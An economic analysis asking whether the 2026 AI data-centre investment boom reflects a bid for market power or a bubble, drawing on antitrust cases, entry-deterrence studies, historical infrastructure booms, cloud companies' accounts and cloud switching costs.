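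Du Pont's planners forecast that prices would be lower in 1980 if the company built than if it held back, but higher after 1984. The FTC's lawyers calculated that building would bring in an extra $387 million between 1975 and 1992, and called this the reward for a future monopoly. A du Pont manager said the later prices would be higher because, if du Pont held back, several rivals would build at once without coordinating and the glut would push prices down. The forecasts are consistent with both explanations, but in the manager's, a single large builder would prevent the overcapacity that competition neglect produces.

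### Why Alcoa lost and du Pont won

Alcoa already had a monopoly, while du Pont was charged with attempting to get one, which requires proof of a more specific intent. Du Pont also had five American competitors and a 42% share in 1977. The commissioners accepted that it had a "remarkably clear blueprint" for capturing the market's growth, and that it wanted prices that would leave its rivals short of money to expand. They still found its conduct reasonable. The plant was an efficient size and no bigger than forecast demand required, nobody alleged that it sold below cost, and a company with du Pont's costs would have had good reason to expand even if it could never raise prices later.

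The incumbent in the Spence–Dixit example would pass most of these tests, even though it built its last ten units to keep a rival out. So the ruling shows that du Pont had an ordinary business reason to build, but not how much it would have built without the strategic reason. The FTC considered Spence's theory but said du Pont's case was different because the company wasn't holding capacity in reserve.

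Purchases of scarce inputs are just as hard to interpret. In the Alcoa case, the government alleged that the company had bought up ore deposits and water-power sites to keep them from others. Alcoa's managers testified that they had expected to need them, and the court accepted their testimony. A hyperscaler that reserves more grid connections than it can use this year could offer the same defence, and it might well be true.

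Du Pont's plan also worked less well than the company had hoped. It aimed for 51.8% of the market in 1978 and got 43%. Total demand in 1977 was about the same as in 1972, and rivals kept running old plants that du Pont had expected pollution rules to close. The company postponed a second production line at De Lisle indefinitely.

The magnesium industry shows that even long-held dominance can end. *The Magnesium Industry in Transition* (Lieberman, 2000) describes how Dow Chemical held a near-monopoly in the United States for much of the twentieth century and took steps to deter new competitors. Dow left the business in 1998.

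### How often incumbents build against newcomers

Court cases involve companies whose behaviour looked suspicious, so they can't show how common the strategy is. Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, looked for the strategy across 38 chemical products using statistical models of investment. An incumbent that builds to deter entry should add plant in conditions where a newcomer would not. Lieberman found that incumbents and entrants generally invested similarly, and that incumbents rarely built excess capacity to keep others out.

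The finding covers only excess capacity. An incumbent that deters entry with plants it runs at full capacity would look like any other growing company in such data. Still, chemical plants are large, expensive and hard to use for anything else, so the industry ought to be a good place to find companies building capacity to deter entry. If that strategy was rare there, an analyst should want good evidence before concluding that AI companies are using it.

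Incumbents behaved differently after a newcomer arrived. In a companion study of 39 products, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries*, Lieberman (1987) found that incumbents in concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer entered, but cut back to make room when another incumbent expanded. He found no such difference in less concentrated industries. So incumbents in concentrated industries did treat newcomers more harshly than one another, but mostly after the newcomers had already paid to enter.

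Airlines offer a cleaner test because researchers can date the threat of entry separately from entry itself. Suppose Southwest Airlines flies from Denver and from Orange County, California, but not between them. It could add that route at little cost, and the airlines already flying it know this. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008) examined 704 routes that Southwest threatened in this way between 1993 and 2004, 533 of which it later entered. The six large incumbents had cut their fares by 17% by the time the threat was in place, and by 29% after Southwest entered. The number of seats they offered did not change significantly. Goolsbee and Syverson suggest that the incumbents cut fares to win customers' loyalty before Southwest arrived.

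Later data show almost the opposite. Lawford (2025), in *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats*, applied the same method to 1999–2022 and found smaller fare cuts, of up to 8% before entry and 18% after it. The cuts before entry lose statistical significance when the calculation allows for errors that persist on each airline's route. But the number of seats was 30% higher when the threat began, and 43% higher when Southwest entered, than two to three years before the threat.

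| | Goolsbee and Syverson | Lawford |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years | 1993–2004 | 1999–2022 |
| Fares once Southwest threatens a route | down 17% | down up to 8% (not robust) |
| Fares after Southwest enters | down 29% | down 18% |
| Seats before entry | no significant change | up 10–40% |

The rise in seats may not be deterrence, though, because it starts as much as six quarters before the threat. Lawford criticises the earlier study because fares were already falling before the threat, and the seat figures have the same problem. Southwest may have picked airports where traffic was growing, in which case the incumbents would have added flights anyway. An airline can also move an aircraft to another route within weeks, so extra seats are a weaker commitment than a chemical plant.

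Other results collected by Lawford vary widely. Tan (2016) found no fare cuts in the year before Southwest entered a route, and Gayle and Wu (2013) estimated that one more potential rival lowers fares by only 1%, compared with 4.5% for one more actual rival. So there is no single figure for how often incumbents choose capacity over price. Chemical producers rarely added capacity in advance. Airlines responded mainly by cutting fares in the older data, and may have responded mainly by adding seats in the newer data.

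### Ships, and shares that have doubled

The market for ships that carry coal, ore and grain shows how much companies overbuild when none of them can hope to monopolise the world's trade. Greenwood and Hanson (2015) follow this market from the 1970s to about 2010. When ships earned a lot, owners paid more for used ships and ordered more new ones. Investors who bought at those times then earned unusually low returns.

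Low returns are a stronger sign of error than falling earnings, because a careful buyer who expects earnings to fall pays less. In a hypothetical example, a buyer pays $60 million for a ship that earns $15 million in the first year and $8 million in the second, and then sells it for $30 million. The buyer gets back $53 million and loses $7 million. A buyer who foresaw the lower earnings and resale value would have paid less than $53 million and made a profit even though earnings fell.

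Shipowners paid too much for new ships even though brokers published figures for the ships on order. This makes it less likely that hyperscalers will avoid the same mistake just because they announce their budgets every quarter. But other features of shipping make overbuilding a worse problem there than in AI. Shipping has many owners, each too small to affect the price, whereas Amazon or Microsoft must know that its own building adds noticeably to supply. Ships also sail for about 25 years, so a glut of ships lasts longer than a glut of chips would.

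A sharp rise in share prices is a less reliable warning than a wave of orders. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) found 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which an American industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the following two years. Yet average returns after such a rise were not unusually low, because many of the other industries kept climbing.

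The risk of a crash grew with the size of the rise. It was about 20% after shares had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, about 50% after 100 points and about 80% after 150. Crashes were also more likely when prices had become volatile or their rise had accelerated, and when companies were issuing a lot of new shares. Several of the 40 cases come from the technology boom of the late 1990s and are really one event, so the sample is smaller than it sounds. The cases also measure what shareholders earned, not whether the factories and networks paid for themselves. Histories of individual booms are more useful for that question.

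### Railways in the 1840s and fibre in the 1990s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway at the end of 1843 and over 6,000 by 1850. At the peak in 1847, railway construction took around 7% of national income, compared with the 2.4% of American GDP that Wachter and Wachter give for the large AI builders in 2026. In the late 1990s, American companies laid fibre-optic cable across the country to carry internet traffic. Both technologies changed the economy, but their investors lost a lot of money.

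| | British railways | American long-distance fibre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who built | Established railways and many new companies, each line with its own act of Parliament | New carriers such as Level 3, Qwest, Williams and Global Crossing, as well as established ones such as WorldCom |
| Who financed | Mainly shareholders, who paid in instalments | Bondholders, banks, shareholders and equipment makers that lent to their customers |
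| How much was used | New lines carried traffic, but receipts per mile fell; about a third of the authorised mileage was never built | Perhaps 5% or less of the fibre in the early 2000s |
| Who lost | Shareholders; share prices fell by about two thirds between 1845 and 1850 | Shareholders and lenders; Williams, Global Crossing and WorldCom all went bankrupt in 2002 |
| Who owned the networks later | A few large regional companies, and four after an act of 1921 | A few large telephone companies |

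The figure for unused fibre exaggerates the waste. Digging the trench is the expensive part, so a sensible company lays far more fibre than it needs while the trench is open. Better equipment also let each strand carry much more data. But the traffic forecasts were wrong too. WorldCom spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, which would have multiplied it almost 2,000 times in three years. A careful estimate was available by 1998, when Coffman and Odlyzko estimated in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* that traffic was doubling about once a year, or growing eightfold in three years.

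Historians disagree about whether railway investors could have foreseen that the lines would not pay. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets*, argues that investors ignored trustworthy figures showing there would be too little traffic. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, finds that share prices were reasonable given dividends over the next year or so, but that investors misjudged the longer term. If Odlyzko is right, the boom was plainly a bubble, but Campbell's account makes this less clear because the long-run evidence was harder to interpret.

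Some railway building was strategic too. Established companies promoted or leased lines to keep competitors out of districts they regarded as their own, and towns backed rival schemes for fear of being bypassed. Mergers began before the crash was over. The London and North Western Railway, one of the largest companies, was formed by merger in 1846. The railways are therefore a mixed case, built both to control territory and because of inflated hopes of traffic.

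Fibre is a clearer example of concentration that no builder planned. Level 3 survived the crash and bought the former Williams network in 2005 and Global Crossing in 2011. CenturyLink, which had developed as a local telephone company in small towns, bought Qwest in 2011 and Level 3 in 2017. It ended up with networks that four rivals had built at enormous cost, though it had taken little part in the building boom. Verizon, another telephone company, bought what was left of WorldCom.

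A crash can concentrate an industry by letting a buyer acquire capacity for less than it cost to build. Suppose five companies each spend 100 on a network and four go bankrupt. If their creditors sell the networks for 20 each, one buyer can get all four for 80, less than the original cost of one. A newcomer would have to spend 100 to build a network and then compete with an owner that needs to earn a return on only 20 per network. The newcomer stays away, just as it would if the owner had built capacity to deter it, but here the barrier results from the creditors' losses.

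If three companies own most of the world's AI data centres in 2040, that will be weak evidence of what they or anyone else intended in 2026, because both the compute-monopoly explanation and the bubble explanation make that outcome fairly likely. The concentration may also matter less than it seems, since the price of sending data over long distances kept falling for years after the fibre networks merged.

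### What is different about AI

The new fibre companies went bankrupt because they owed more than their networks could earn. The hyperscalers have large businesses besides AI, so losses that would destroy a neocloud might only lower their profits for a few years. If demand disappoints, ownership is most likely to change among neoclouds, AI developers and the firms that borrowed to build sites for them. The hyperscalers would then be the obvious buyers, as the telephone companies were for fibre. However, their own commitments could stop them, because a company that has promised as much in future payments as Meta may not want to buy other firms' half-empty data centres.

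Buyers of a bankrupt data centre would also be getting chips that wear out sooner than fibre or railway lines. Fibre laid in 1999 still carried traffic twenty years later, and some lines from the 1840s carry trains today. The building and its power connection would give the buyer a lasting advantage, but the chips would provide little cheap computing capacity after a few years. Short hardware lives also make Alcoa and du Pont imperfect guides to deterrence, because a smelter or a pigment plant commits its owner for far longer than a server does.

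Alcoa and du Pont each had an advantage that rivals could not copy quickly. Alcoa had its patents, and du Pont later had its process for using cheap ore. The cloud companies, by contrast, buy many of the same chips from the same suppliers. The closest equivalent to du Pont's process is the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. If those chips gave either company a large enough cost advantage, it would have an ordinary reason to take most of the market's growth, and proving that it had any other motive would be harder.

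The concentrated chemical industries are probably the closest comparison, because four companies are building at once. Incumbents in those industries built less when another incumbent expanded and more when a newcomer did. If hyperscalers behaved the same way, Amazon would slow down when Microsoft expanded and speed up when CoreWeave, a newcomer, did. So far all four have raised their spending plans in the same year, which looks more like incumbents competing with each other than acting together against newcomers. It may also just mean that their customers' orders are growing at the same time.

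## Company accounts and the price of computing power

The sales and contracts that Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported at the end of October 2026 show customers' orders growing at all three companies at the same time, though every figure is incomplete.

### Sales, profits and contracts

Google Cloud grew fastest, with revenue up 103% in a year. Its growth in the previous quarter was 82%, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Azure grew 48%, more than the roughly 45% Microsoft had forecast in July (EconoTimes, *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%*, 2026). Microsoft also published Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars for the first time (Bishop, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, 2026). AWS's annual revenue rate of $184 billion equals about $46 billion a quarter, roughly 39% more than the $33.0 billion it brought in a year earlier.

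| Cloud business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 ($bn) | Growth in a year | Parent company's free cash flow in the quarter ($bn) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | about 46 | about 39% | negative |
| Azure | 33.2 | 48% | about 19 |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | −9.1 |

Google Cloud rents out computing power, but part of its growth now comes from selling complete systems built around Google's own AI chip, the TPU, which customers install in their own data centres. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to growth, but Google did not give the amount. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, called growth without them "very, very strong". Google earns money from a rented chip every year but from a sold one only once, so growth from TPU systems is weaker evidence about future revenue.

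Google Cloud's operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, and its margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2%, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese version of Alphabet's earnings call. According to 杨's *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (2026), Microsoft reports Azure's profit only as part of a new division that also contains Microsoft 365 and server licences. That division made $40.6 billion on sales of $76.8 billion.

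Profits also look better while a company is building quickly, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the quarter but charged $8.4 billion of depreciation. With servers depreciated over six years and buildings over 20, that quarter's spending will add about $1.6 billion to quarterly costs once everything is running. Capital Brief reported that Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, warned after the first quarter that depreciation and energy costs would keep reducing profits.

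A company's backlog, the sales it has contracted but not yet delivered, is better evidence about the next few years. Google Cloud's backlog stood at $561 billion, and Alphabet expects just over 55% of it, about $309 billion, to become revenue within 24 months. Two years at the present rate of sales would bring in $246 billion, so Google Cloud would keep growing even if nobody signed another contract. Microsoft's backlog for all its business customers rose 73% to $677 billion. Its new bookings fell 12%, but 格隆汇 attributes the drop to an unusually large Azure order a year earlier.

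The value of a backlog depends on whether the customers pay. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found in Alphabet's quarterly filing that its $567.7 billion backlog includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake. Zitron's point about dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic also applies to such contracts.

### Cash and commitments

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the quarter, according to Fitzgerald. Microsoft's was positive, with $58.0 billion of operating cash flow and $39.4 billion of cash capex. Over twelve months the four companies together had $62.4 billion left after investment, 70% less than a year before.

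A company can have negative free cash flow even if all its investments are profitable. Suppose every $100 spent on data centres brings in $23 a year for six years, a 10% annual return. A company that spends $100 in the first year, $200 in the second and $400 in the third collects only $69 in the third year, so its free cash flow that year is -$331. Its cash flow over those three years would be the same if the equipment earned money for only three years instead of six, but the company would then lose money on every investment.

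Alphabet's free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion also reflects two items that have little to do with building: a $5.2 billion European fine and $3.2 billion of additional inventory. Without them it would have been close to zero. Rijo reports that inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. Kurian told investors that Google has signed contracts for all the TPU inventory. If so, the cash should come back when Google delivers the systems.

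The $924 billion of purchase commitments is a larger concern because it is 1.6 times Alphabet's backlog, the amount customers have promised to pay it. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because Alphabet also needs servers and electricity for Search and YouTube, and the commitments include video rights. The commitments also extend past 2031, whereas Alphabet expects more than half of the cloud backlog to become revenue within two years.

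Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centres and power equipment. Rijo explains that Alphabet would have to pay if the data centres' tenants did not. Tenants are most likely to fail to pay when demand for computing is weak, and Google's own cloud business would probably be struggling at the same time. Neither free cash flow nor capex includes this risk.

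### Whether compute is scarce

Amy Hood of Microsoft has reported more demand than supply, and Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said a shortage of compute was holding Google back as well. Even so, developers adopted Google's new AI model, Gemini 4 Argon, 3.5 times as fast in its first week as they had Gemini 3.

Executives who want investors to accept a large budget have a reason to make such claims, but some of their decisions support those claims. Alphabet plans to use more computing capacity from other companies in the fourth quarter, although it expects this to reduce its cloud margin. It would have little reason to pay for that capacity if many of its own data centres were empty. Microsoft's engineers got more out of existing chips and storage and gave the freed capacity to Foundry, the company's platform for AI models. Microsoft also got higher prices than it had expected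 for use of the best models, according to 格隆汇.

Google also reports that its AI models process almost 32 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute for developers and companies that connect to them directly. That is 40% more than in the previous quarter and over four times as many as a year earlier. The number of chips in use has probably grown more slowly, because newer chips and better software process more tokens for the same money.

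A data centre could run at full capacity and still lose money, because the AI products it serves may bring in little revenue or be expensive to run. Alphabet admitted that questions in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, currently bring in less advertising money. Meta told investors that its AI, Muse, is "very compute-intensive to run". Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as efficient within a year, which would let it become profitable once sales have grown.

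Google Cloud's margin suggests that its prices cover its costs, at least if its servers last as long as the company assumes in its accounts. The margin matters because customers would also queue for computing power priced below cost.

The hourly rent of a particular chip would be better evidence than a cloud company's total revenue. Suppose a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, and customers rent it 80% of the time. To earn 10% a year, the owner needs about $1.31 an hour after running costs if the chip lasts six years, and about $2.30 if it lasts three. At $2 an hour, the owner would earn more than 10% over six years but less than 10% over three. Clouds publish list prices, but their largest customers negotiate their own, and company accounts don't separate what old chips earn from what new ones earn. The accounts therefore contain only indirect evidence on prices. Microsoft's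 higher prices for AI models and Google's wider margin both suggest that compute was scarce in the autumn of 2026.

This is good evidence against the claim that the industry already has too much capacity, but weak evidence about the capacity still under construction. In the earlier example of competition neglect, the four firms sold everything they had at twice its cost until their new sites opened, when the price fell to half the cost. Just before the fall, each firm could have truthfully told investors that business was excellent. Long contracts protect today's cloud providers from such a fall for a while, but most of Google's contracts will bring in their revenue within two years, and a server bought this autumn has to earn money for six years.

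### What a year's spending has to earn

Whether the investment pays depends on how much the new assets bring in each year and for how long. An asset that costs C and lasts n years has to yield the following amount each year, after operating costs, to return r:

yearly yield = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

The top of the four companies' combined guidance for 2026 is $740 billion. Applying Alphabet's split to all of it puts 65% into servers and 35% into buildings. The other assumptions are a 10% return and buildings that last 20 years.

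| Life of the servers | Servers must yield ($bn a year) | Buildings must yield ($bn a year) | Total ($bn a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 years | 110 | 30 | 141 |
| 4 years | 152 | 30 | 182 |
| 3 years | 193 | 30 | 224 |
| 1 year | 529 | 30 | 560 |

These sums cover only one year's spending and assume that a server earns the same amount every year. In practice, it earns most when it is new. If its earnings fell by 30% a year, servers that last six years, together with the buildings, would have to bring in about $237 billion in the first year, more than in the three-year case. A steady fall in the price of computing can therefore be as damaging as a short server life.

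Google Cloud offers the best chance to compare such a requirement with results. In the four quarters up to June 2026, Alphabet's capex was $132 billion. By the same formula, that spending has to yield about $25 billion a year if servers last six years, or $40 billion if they last three. Google Cloud's quarterly operating profit grew by $7.5 billion over the year, or $30 billion at an annual rate. Operating profit is measured after depreciation, which the formula already covers, so some depreciation has to be added back. Alphabet's total depreciation rose by $11 billion at an annual rate, but part of that belongs to other businesses, so the comparable gain is between $30 billion and $41 billion.

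So far, Google's spending has paid for itself if its servers last six years, and may nearly have done so if they last three. This understates the return, because much of the equipment also serves Search and YouTube. But the gain includes profits from TPU systems supplied to customers, whose cost is not in Google's capex, and it reflects prices during a shortage.

The 2026 spending needs a larger return. Meta has to earn its share of that return mostly from advertising, which leaves about $600 billion of spending by the three cloud companies. That has to yield $114 billion a year if servers last six years, or $181 billion if they last three. If AWS, Azure and Google Cloud kept their present growth rates for another year, they would add about $260 billion of annual revenue. Over the past year, Google Cloud kept between 48 and 66 cents of each additional dollar of revenue after operating costs,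 depending on how much depreciation is attributed to it. If AWS and Azure kept the same share, the three would gain roughly $125 billion to $175 billion a year after operating costs.

That would cover the cost of servers that last six years, but not of servers that last three. It also wouldn't be enough if the servers' earnings fell by 30% a year, because the three companies would then need about $192 billion in the first year. The estimate also extrapolates from a very good year, as investors mistakenly do in the simplest model of a bubble. Google Cloud's contracts support continued growth, but not at the present rate. They average about $154 billion a year for the next two years, whereas another doubling would take Google Cloud's revenue to about $250 billion.

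Meta needs about $27 billion a year from its 2026 spending. Its sales are growing by about $53 billion a year, but its advertising business was already growing before the AI boom, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase comes from AI.

AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together have sales of about $440 billion a year, but their AI revenue must be smaller because that total includes ordinary storage, databases and websites, as well as Google's office software. Adding the sales of OpenAI and Anthropic would count some revenue twice, because both companies pay much of what they earn to the cloud providers. A proper comparison would need each company's revenue from AI alone, the electricity and staff costs of producing it, and the age of the chips used.

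The required yields also don't establish a company's motive for investing. The company might expect the $141 billion because customers are waiting for computing power or because it hopes to raise prices later.

### Long accounting lives and lock-in

Kshirsagar and Chen (2025), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, link the way companies account for AI chips to a bid for market power. They argue that the chips last one to three years but companies spread their cost over five or six, which makes reported costs too low and reported profits too high. The profits attract cheap capital and let cloud companies sell computing to OpenAI, Anthropic and other partners below its true cost. The AI developers then sell their models cheaply to businesses, which spend months building them into their work. By the time the real costs appear, in the fourth or fifth year, these customers find it too expensive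 to leave.

The argument combines both explanations of the boom. The investment might never earn back its cost, as in a bubble, and still leave its owners with customers who cannot easily switch. The argument is also more specific than Burry's remark about an oligopoly, because it includes a way for the money to turn into market power.

Kshirsagar and Chen call the accounting difference a "capital subsidy". A company that spends $50 billion on chips reports costs of $8.3 billion a year if it assumes a six-year life, and $16.7 billion if it assumes three. They estimate the annual subsidy for the whole industry at $25 billion, based on spending of $300 billion in 2025. If capex of $740 billion is split the way Alphabet splits its own, the difference is about $80 billion a year for the 2026 purchases alone.

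That difference isn't cash, however, and a longer accounting life helps a company only if it misleads investors or the company's own managers. Kshirsagar and Chen themselves report that analysts at Barclays cut profit forecasts by up to 10% to allow for shorter lives, so at least some investors can correct for it. Anyone can also look at free cash flow, which doesn't depend on how long accountants think a chip will last and is now negative at three of the four companies.

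The effect also fades once spending levels off. If an industry spent $150 billion on chips every year, depreciating them over six years instead of three would lower its reported costs by $25 billion in the first year, $50 billion in the second and $75 billion in the third. The difference would then shrink to zero by the sixth year. It lasts longer when spending keeps growing, as it has so far.

In their best-known estimate, Kshirsagar and Chen put AI companies' revenue shortfall in 2030 at over $1.5 trillion a year. The consulting firm Bain put it at about $800 billion, and they raise that figure by allowing for shorter chip lives. They start with capex of $250–300 billion a year, add $40–50 billion for faster replacement, and divide the total by a required return of 15–20%. From the revenue this seems to require, they subtract the $200–300 billion they expect AI applications to earn.

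Dividing yearly spending by a rate of return is a mistake, because it gives the amount of capital whose annual return would equal that spending, not the revenue needed to pay for it. The change in method also accounts for most of the increase from Bain's $800 billion. With the middle of each range, the method gives a gap of about $1.3 trillion before any adjustment for chip lives and about $1.6 trillion after it, so shorter lives add around a quarter of a trillion dollars.

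Their capex figure, by contrast, is too low, since four companies alone are spending well over twice as much in 2026. Suppose those companies spent $740 billion in each of five years. By the end, they would need to earn about $704 billion a year from the assets if servers lasted six years and $732 billion if they lasted three. The totals are close because in the three-year case the servers from the first two years would already be gone. With only three fifths as many servers to earn slightly more money, the companies would have to charge about 75% more for the use of each one. It is hard to charge that much to customers who can buy elsewhere, so a company that needed to would have a strong reason to want customers with no alternative.

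The theory also predicts low prices during the years when customers choose their suppliers. Google Cloud's results don't fit this prediction well. Even if all of Alphabet's depreciation belonged to the cloud business, and shorter asset lives doubled it, Google Cloud would still have made about $2.8 billion in the quarter, a margin of 9%. On average, then, it probably doesn't sell computing below cost. It could still give a few important customers large discounts, though, and Alphabet accounts for part of the cost of developing its AI models outside the cloud business.

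### How quickly chips and models age

Kshirsagar and Chen base the short physical life on a remark by an unnamed Google architect, who told the trade press that heavily used AI chips last one to two years and three at most. One anonymous remark is weak evidence for a claim about every data centre. With a life of one year, the servers that cloud companies buy in 2026 would have to bring in about $430 billion, nearly as much as the three clouds' present revenue. These companies know how often their own chips fail, and it's difficult to see why their managers would keep ordering servers if the chips wore out that quickly.

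Alphabet's accounts still assume that servers last six years, not the four that the paper gives for Google. This is only the company's estimate, but it can be tested against how long servers stay useful. Those bought in 2023, during the first rush after ChatGPT, turned three in 2026. If they had become useless, Alphabet would have had to write off about half of what it paid for them. Its depreciation shows no obvious sign of this, having risen 49% in the third quarter, while capex had been roughly doubling for a year. However, the 2023 purchases were small by today's standards, so a write-off could be hard to detect in the total.

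Obsolescence is a stronger argument than failure. The paper puts the cost of processing a token on Nvidia's H100 chip at about five times the cost on its successor. Suppose a new chip does five times the work and rents for $5 an hour. Customers will then pay no more than $1 an hour for the old one. If electricity and upkeep cost 40 cents an hour, the owner will still run the old chip, but it will earn 60 cents an hour instead of several dollars. The chip is then still worth running for six years, but its owner recovers most of the purchase price in the first two or three years or not at all.

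Shortages can lengthen or shorten a chip's useful life. When nobody can get enough new chips, customers pay well for old ones, and a six-year life seems reasonable. But when electricity limits computing capacity, an old chip takes up a power connection that a new one could use to do five times the work, so it makes sense to replace the old chip while it still runs. Income from a four-year-old chip during the present shortage is therefore a poor guide to what it will earn once new chips and power are easy to get.

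*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that AI models lose about 96% of their value in a year. Chips lose value much more slowly, because a server that ran last year's model can run this year's. An AI developer therefore has to earn back the cost of training a model within about a year or raise more money, while the cloud company that supplies it needs customers for six years.

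Such rapid ageing also counts against the paper's other premise, that AI capabilities are reaching a plateau. If they had levelled off in 2025, an old model would have remained nearly as good as a new one. But two weeks after Argon, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which beat Argon in almost every field and came first in an independent ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Pichai said that Google teams using Argon were delivering 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. He was describing his own company's product, but customers who pay above-forecast prices for the best models evidently notice a difference too.

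Kshirsagar and Chen wrote that if they were wrong about this, companies that built large training clusters early would keep an advantage through better models, and it would matter less how deeply customers had built a model into their work. Continued progress therefore weakens their argument about lock-in but strengthens the case for another route to market power, in which only a few companies can afford to train the next model. The short leads that Korinek and Vipra describe make that route less certain, because a company that trains the best model may have to match a better one within months.

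Progress also makes staying with an inferior model a greater disadvantage. A business that would not switch models for a 5% improvement may switch to one that can finish work its current model cannot. It may not have to leave its cloud provider, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell access to models from several developers. The business can then change models every few months while keeping its data, security settings and billing with the same provider.

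## Cloud customers, new suppliers and competition cases

A business that changes AI models every few months may still stay with one cloud provider for ten years. It may like the service, but leaving also costs money, and the cost grows as the business stores more data and writes more software for that provider's systems.

### What it costs to leave

Cloud providers usually let customers put data in for free and charge them to take it out. AWS's list price falls from 9 to 5 cents a gigabyte as the volume grows, so moving a million gigabytes costs a little over $50,000. Since 2024 the three largest clouds have waived this fee for customers who leave altogether. A business that keeps its data in one cloud and runs its AI in another usually still pays a fee each time data moves between them.

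Proprietary services are a bigger obstacle to switching providers. A program written for DynamoDB, Amazon's own database, contains commands that work on no other database. Using the service saves a business the work of running a database, but the business would have to rewrite and retest the program if it moved. Its engineers would also have to learn the new provider's tools and security settings.

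A hypothetical business spends $10 million a year on cloud computing, and a rival provider offers the same service for 15% less.

| Cost of moving | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Transferring two million gigabytes at 5 cents each | $0.1 million, once |
| Rewriting software (ten engineers for a year) | $2.0 million, once |
| Retraining staff | $0.3 million, once |
| Running both clouds for two months | $1.4 million, once |
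| Microsoft licences that cost more on the rival's cloud | $0.4 million a year |

The business would pay $3.8 million to move and then save $1.1 million a year, so it would need about three and a half years to recover the cost. Free data transfer would shorten that by about a month.

The table assumes that the business waits until its discount agreement runs out. Large customers often promise to spend a set amount over several years in return for lower prices. If this business has promised $10 million a year and moves $3 million of work to a rival halfway through the agreement, it still owes its old provider the full $10 million. The rival then has to compete with computing that the customer has to pay for anyway. Customers sign these agreements willingly, though, and a long British inquiry into the cloud market did not conclude that the agreements harmed competition.

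Microsoft sets the licence prices for Windows Server and its database, SQL Server, which many businesses run. If a licence costs more on AWS than on Azure, AWS has to offer cheaper computing to make up the difference. In the example, the rival would have to undercut the old provider by 19% instead of 15% to save the customer as much as it would if licence prices were equal. Charging more for licences on rivals' clouds raises their costs directly, and Microsoft doesn't need to build anything to do it. CISPE, a trade group of European cloud companies, complained about such charges in 2022 and later settled with Microsoft, according to ITPro's *Microsoft to face UK competition probe over business software practices*. Google complained to the European Commission in 2024 that Windows Server could cost five times as much on a rival's cloud. That figure comes from a competitor, and Google withdrew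 the complaint in late 2025 after the Commission opened its own cloud investigations.

### Whether AI makes leaving harder

The choice of an AI model rarely ties a business to one cloud, since all three of the largest clouds offer Anthropic's Claude, for example. The connections around the model are harder to move. An AI agent that handles customers' complaints has to read orders, emails and payment records, and it needs permission for each. Each cloud manages these permissions through its own identity and access management system. A business with hundreds of agents would have to rebuild these permissions on a new cloud, and a mistake could expose private data. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began collecting evidence on these systems on 19 November, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The CMA is also asking developers about Kubernetes, open-source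 software for running programs across many machines. Kubernetes runs on every large cloud, so it should make programs easy to move, but a program may still depend on one cloud's permission system.

The European Commission thinks AI strengthens the largest cloud providers. In a June press release, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), it called their AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor in cloud procurement". It added that AWS and Azure appear to keep a large part of the extra demand that AI creates. But if AI decides which cloud a customer picks, a rival with better AI can win customers who have not yet picked one. Keeping the extra demand is closer to lock-in, although customers may also add AI at their present provider because it is convenient.

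AI may even make it easier to leave. Coding agents, one of the first large markets for AI, are good at translating programs from one set of commands to another. If they halved the cost of rewriting in the example, the business would recover its money in about two and a half years. Equal licence prices would have the same effect. However, coding agents can't release a business from a spending commitment, and a bank would still test the new system for months before trusting it with payments.

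AI developers have weaker ties to any one cloud than most businesses do. They buy chips in bulk, employ engineers who can adapt software to different hardware, and spend enough to make the effort worthwhile. Anthropic buys from Amazon and Google and also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its Colossus data centre (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute*). Authorities' findings about hospitals and retailers therefore don't apply to AI developers, who take a disproportionate share of the new capacity.

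### The British inquiry

The CMA's inquiry ran from October 2023 to July 2025 and covered processing, storage and other shared infrastructure that customers rent on demand. The independent group in charge concluded that competition was "not working well", according to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025). National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market* reports that Microsoft and AWS together received up to 70% of British customers' cloud spending. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year, and both companies had earned returns above their cost of capital for several years.

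A low switching rate is weak evidence by itself, because satisfied customers stay too. High returns make it more convincing, since in a competitive market a rival should have been able to win customers with a lower price. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* puts the British cloud market at £10.5 billion, so if prices were 5% above the competitive level, customers would be overpaying by £500 million a year.

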